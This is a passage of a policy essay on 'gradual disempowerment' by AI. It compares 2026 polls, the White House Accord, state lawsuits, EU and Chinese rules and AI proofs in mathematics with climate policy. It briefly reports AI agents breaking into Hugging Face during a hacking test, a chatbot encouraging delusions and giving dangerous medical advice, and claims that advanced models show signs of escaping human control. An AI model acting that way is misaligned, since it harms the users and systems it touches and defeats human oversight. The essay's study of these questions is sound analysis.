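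Perlman's objection is strong against the words "death sentence". Hartzog and Silbey argue from the general character of AI systems and offer no measurements of institutions before and after adopting them. Their argument is more convincing for some uses of AI than others. Using AI to transcribe hearings leaves judges' judgement intact, but using it to draft rulings may not. If anything, Horwitz's point makes the comparison with climate change look worse. Institutions that were already losing trust and commitment would be in a poor state to restrain AI, even if AI had done little of the damage.

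### Capacity that nobody has tested

No study has yet shown that AI caused a government to lose its ability to respond to AI. This is limited reassurance, because an institution can lose an ability long before anyone finds out. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system assess safety reports for ten years and keeps issuing decisions at the usual rate. Its staff would discover whether they could still assess a report themselves only when they had to, perhaps while investigating the company that supplies the system.

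Climate change does much less to weaken the institutions that would have to respond to it. A government that has put off a carbon tax for twenty years can still introduce one, using much the same tax office and the same kind of fuel records.

Institutions can find out what they can still do by practising, as hospitals do when they test their emergency generators. A benefits office could handle one week's claims a year without AI and compare the results. RAND's advice to preserve the ability to reverse course depends on such exercises, because an institution cannot be sure of an ability it has not used. But someone still has to fix the weaknesses an exercise reveals. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's preparations would not be sufficient for a severe one. When COVID-19 arrived just over three years later,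 the government had not acted on many of the lessons.

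## How wide the gap between awareness and action is in 2026

In 2026, parliaments, regulators and courts could still restrain AI, and most Americans told pollsters they wanted more restraint. How wide the gap between awareness and action looks depends on whether one means AI's dangers in general or the loss of human influence in particular.

### How worried people are about AI

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults, with a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans.

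About eight in ten Americans polled said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But "human control" can mean very different things, so someone who fears killer robots and someone who wants a person to decide benefit claims could give the same answer. One Minnesota truck driver, speaking about the poll's themes, mentioned both the killer robots of *The Terminator* and self-driving trucks that might take his job.

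*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI in October, up from 60% in December 2025. Only 12% wanted less. Even among frequent users of AI, 62% wanted more.

People can want AI regulated more without making it a priority when they vote. When Navigator asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21% included AI. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% picked inflation and the cost of living. Since 66% wanted AI regulated more, at least two thirds of that group left it out of their top five. A politician who ignored them would probably lose few votes, though perhaps more each month if AI keeps rising up the list.

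*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The result is a little more informative because the question mentioned that drawback. The poll also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

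### What people know about gradual disempowerment

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those polled, 52% chose human misuse and 33% chose autonomous agents. Neither option covers gradual disempowerment, which can happen even when AI does exactly what its owners ask and nobody intends harm.

In October 2026, 21 months after Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, CBS News still assumed that its readers didn't know about gradual disempowerment when it titled an article *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Headline writers like to promise something new, so this is weak evidence of what the public knows, but none of these polls asked people whether they had heard of gradual disempowerment or thought it was happening.

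The closest evidence is a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 American adults, which asked about futures that AI companies describe as successes. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 65% opposed a world without work. Teslo connects these answers to gradual disempowerment, and thinks most people sense that such futures would erode their control even if they can't name the process.

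The answers show that most people dislike where the process would end, but not that they recognise the steps towards it or would refuse them. Someone who rejects a world run by AI may still be glad to let AI pick their pension fund. Answers about such distant choices also seem to depend on the wording. In the Blue Rose survey, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, whereas CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

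Other surveys suggest that people have noticed parts of the problem. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a survey of over 7,300 adults who expected AI to increase economic growth but not employment. That is close to the first stage of the hypothesis, an economy that grows while needing people less. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), people who rated AI negatively most often said, in their own words, that it erodes human abilities and connections. But they were describing a loss for individuals, and a society of less capable people could still control its government.

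Pew has also asked Americans directly about their influence over AI in one field, and 53% felt they had little or no control over its use in their healthcare (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*). Patients may never have had much control over which scanner or software a hospital buys, so this figure alone can't show a loss. Repeating the question every year, and asking it about work, public services and politics too, would give governments the start of a record.

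The public is widely alarmed about AI but has probably not heard of gradual disempowerment. A government that followed the polls would act on rogue agents, scams and lost jobs, and it might do a great deal about them without addressing gradual disempowerment.

### What the White House Accord covers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

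The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

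In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But the White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

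The accord deals with unsafe models. A bank could still replace all its loan officers with a model that an auditor found to follow every instruction and resist every hacker. The accord puts no duties on employers who use AI, and Microsoft and Amazon, which sell AI services to many offices, have not signed it.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss other kinds of measures, including requirements for human oversight, limits on AI's autonomy in selected areas and taxes on the revenue it generates (summarised in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, 2026). The accord has no equivalent of the tax, and it doesn't limit what customers may delegate. Its audits might still be useful if auditors published how much of a company's own work AI does and how closely people check it.

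### What the lawsuits are about

American states have been more forceful. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press, the eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

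California sued on 16 November over a different harm, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a July test of their hacking skills. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating whether AI companies have broken consumer protection law, and has demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

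The claim about delusions overlaps with the distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues looked for in conversations with Claude. Otherwise these cases have little to do with lost influence. Consumer protection law is meant for customers whom a company has misled or injured, but gradual disempowerment could result from products that satisfy their customers. The people who lose most may not even be customers. If a bank dismisses a loan officer because AI can do the job, the officer has no obvious claim against the company that built the model, and a court would struggle to put a price on a smaller share of influence.

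The lawsuits could still slow the process by making AI more expensive to build and sell, but another suit could have the opposite effect. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. If courts accepted that argument, companies would need the government's permission before agreeing to slow down together.

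### Europe and China

European law comes closest to protecting human influence for its own sake. Since 2018 the EU's data protection regulation has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims, to design them so that a person can oversee them and overrule the result. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027.

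An official who can overrule an AI system may still not do so. EconoTimes cites an August 2026 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people repeatedly asked to approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention. The European rules also protect one decision at a time, so an employer can keep a person in charge of hiring and still hire far fewer people.

By late 2026, EU leaders were also worried about having too little AI. When they met in Dublin on 13 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven large computing centres, costing about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. Wanting more AI need not conflict with the AI Act, since a country can build AI and regulate its use, but it gives governments a reason to keep the rules light.

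China combines stronger warnings with a bigger push for adoption. In November its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system. The same month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned about AI disobeying people, saying that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human control. Meanwhile, the government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets mean the government wants more delegation to AI.

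Chinese labour law offers workers some protection against being replaced by AI. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration case in which a company had dismissed a map-data worker because AI had taken over the task. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful. Such a rule directly slows replacement, but companies can still decline to hire new people, and the rule doesn't give Chinese citizens more say over their government.

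### Faster than climate policy, by one clock

Concern about climate change is much older, so a fair comparison of pace measures each problem from the year it became a major public issue. For climate change, 1988 is a reasonable choice, because governments founded the IPCC that year and the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun. For AI, the obvious equivalent is 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

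| Step | Climate change | Years after 1988 | AI | Years after 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | IPCC, 1988 | 0 | UN panel, 2025 | 3 |
| First framework treaty opens for signature | UN climate convention, 1992 | 4 | Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | 2 |
| Major binding EU law | Emissions trading directive, 2003 | 15 | AI Act, 2024 | 2 |
| US states sue major companies | Power companies, 2004 | 16 | OpenAI, 2026 | 4 |

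By this count, AI policy is well ahead except for the scientific panel. But the result depends heavily on the starting year. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the dangers of advanced AI. Counting from then, the four steps took 11, 10, 10 and 12 years, so AI policy was much slower than climate policy to get a panel and a treaty, and only somewhat faster to get the EU law and the lawsuits. If the count starts in 2025, with gradual disempowerment itself, there are hardly any steps to compare.

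Action on AI came quickly partly because lawmakers could adapt existing product safety rules and data protection law, and because ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of voters within a few years. The chatbot suits also concern children and patients who say they have already been harmed, while a state suing a power company in 2004 had to argue mainly about future damage.

Early action can also achieve little. In the 1992 climate convention, rich countries accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but US emissions in 2000 were about 14% higher than in 1990. Eight states sued five power companies in 2004, and the Supreme Court ruled against the states in 2011. The White House Accord is voluntary, like the 1992 aim, but the climate convention at least named a result that people could check. A company can meet every deadline in the accord by hiring people, writing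 documents and holding a meeting.

### Why counting laws can mislead

By another common measure, governments are doing a lot about AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 131 AI-related laws passed by US states in 2024, up from 49 the year before.

Climate policy shows that the number of laws passed can be a poor measure of their effect. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser studied about 1,800 climate laws in 133 countries for a 2020 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. They estimated that once a law had been in place for more than three years, it lowered a country's emissions per unit of GDP by about 1.8% on average. The effects of many such laws add up, but an economy growing by 3% a year would cancel a single law's 1.8% cut in about seven months if nothing else changed.

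Nobody can yet make such an estimate for a law meant to protect human influence, and most AI laws have other purposes. A ban on faked videos of election candidates and California's Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024 each count as one law. The Californian law requires health insurers to have a doctor or other qualified professional, not AI, decide that a treatment is medically unnecessary. It preserves a human decision that insurers had a financial reason to automate, so it may matter more for gradual disempowerment than dozens of laws on faked videos.

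The following year, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. A count of laws leaves this bill out, although it came closer to the concern of Kulveit and colleagues than most of those that passed. Some of the laws that passed may not survive, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

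A better tally would include only measures that keep a decision, a skill or a source of income in human hands, and would note whether anyone enforces them. The European rules, the Californian insurance law and the Beijing ruling would qualify, but the accord and most of the lawsuits would not. Even the qualifying measures were mostly responses to unfair treatment of individuals, so their effect on collective influence is a by-product.

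### Mathematics in autumn 2026

In a few months, mathematicians faced something like the loss of influence that the hypothesis predicts for everyone over years. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of the field's most famous problems, on the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Alpöge had guided the company's AI, Claude, until it "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

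On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks.

The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Someone reading a line a second, without sleep, would need more than six months to finish it. The result is certain, but that doesn't tell anyone why it is true. Five days later, a 76,000-line version appeared, which the same reader could finish in under a day. Reading it wouldn't amount to understanding it, but the shorter version suggests that people, with AI's help, may be able to recover some of what the first proof left obscure.

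One part of the profession acted within months. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, a field close to mathematics, adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. Its committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each paper now needs a video of an author explaining the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Separately, a group of researchers urged hiring committees to consider only a few of a candidate's recent works and to test how well the candidate understands them, as Lance Fortnow describes in *How Will We Judge?*.

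Use of AI did not fall. Quanta Magazine reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. STOC listed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 at each of the two previous meetings, despite a limit of five per author.

These figures don't prove that the response failed. STOC allows authors and reviewers to use AI, so its committee wasn't trying to reduce AI use. A disclosed AI contribution could be a whole proof or a search for earlier papers, and an author who used AI may still fully understand the result. A better test of the response is whether the authors in the videos can explain their theorems.

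Still, the case is evidence against the idea that people fail to act mainly because they don't know. These researchers knew what was happening, cared about it and controlled their own conferences, yet they chose rules that accommodate AI. Each researcher has good reason to keep using AI, because someone else's agents may solve in a weekend a problem that he or she has spent two years on without it. The rules change what researchers have to do to get credit, but they don't remove that pressure.

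Mathematics is also unusually well placed to respond quickly. Its results are public, unlike most of a ministry's work, so within days everyone could see what AI had done. A programme committee of a few dozen people can change a conference's rules in one meeting, without winning an election or defeating a lobby. Most importantly, mathematicians want understanding for its own sake, whereas most customers pay for results.

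In another respect, a society is better placed than a profession. Mathematicians can't stop an AI company from working on the next famous problem, and the Fields medallists could only object. A parliament can tax the company, limit what it sells or require employers to keep people involved in certain decisions. But STOC can insist on its videos because researchers badly want a place at the conference. An employer who no longer needs people's work has no such reason to accept their terms.
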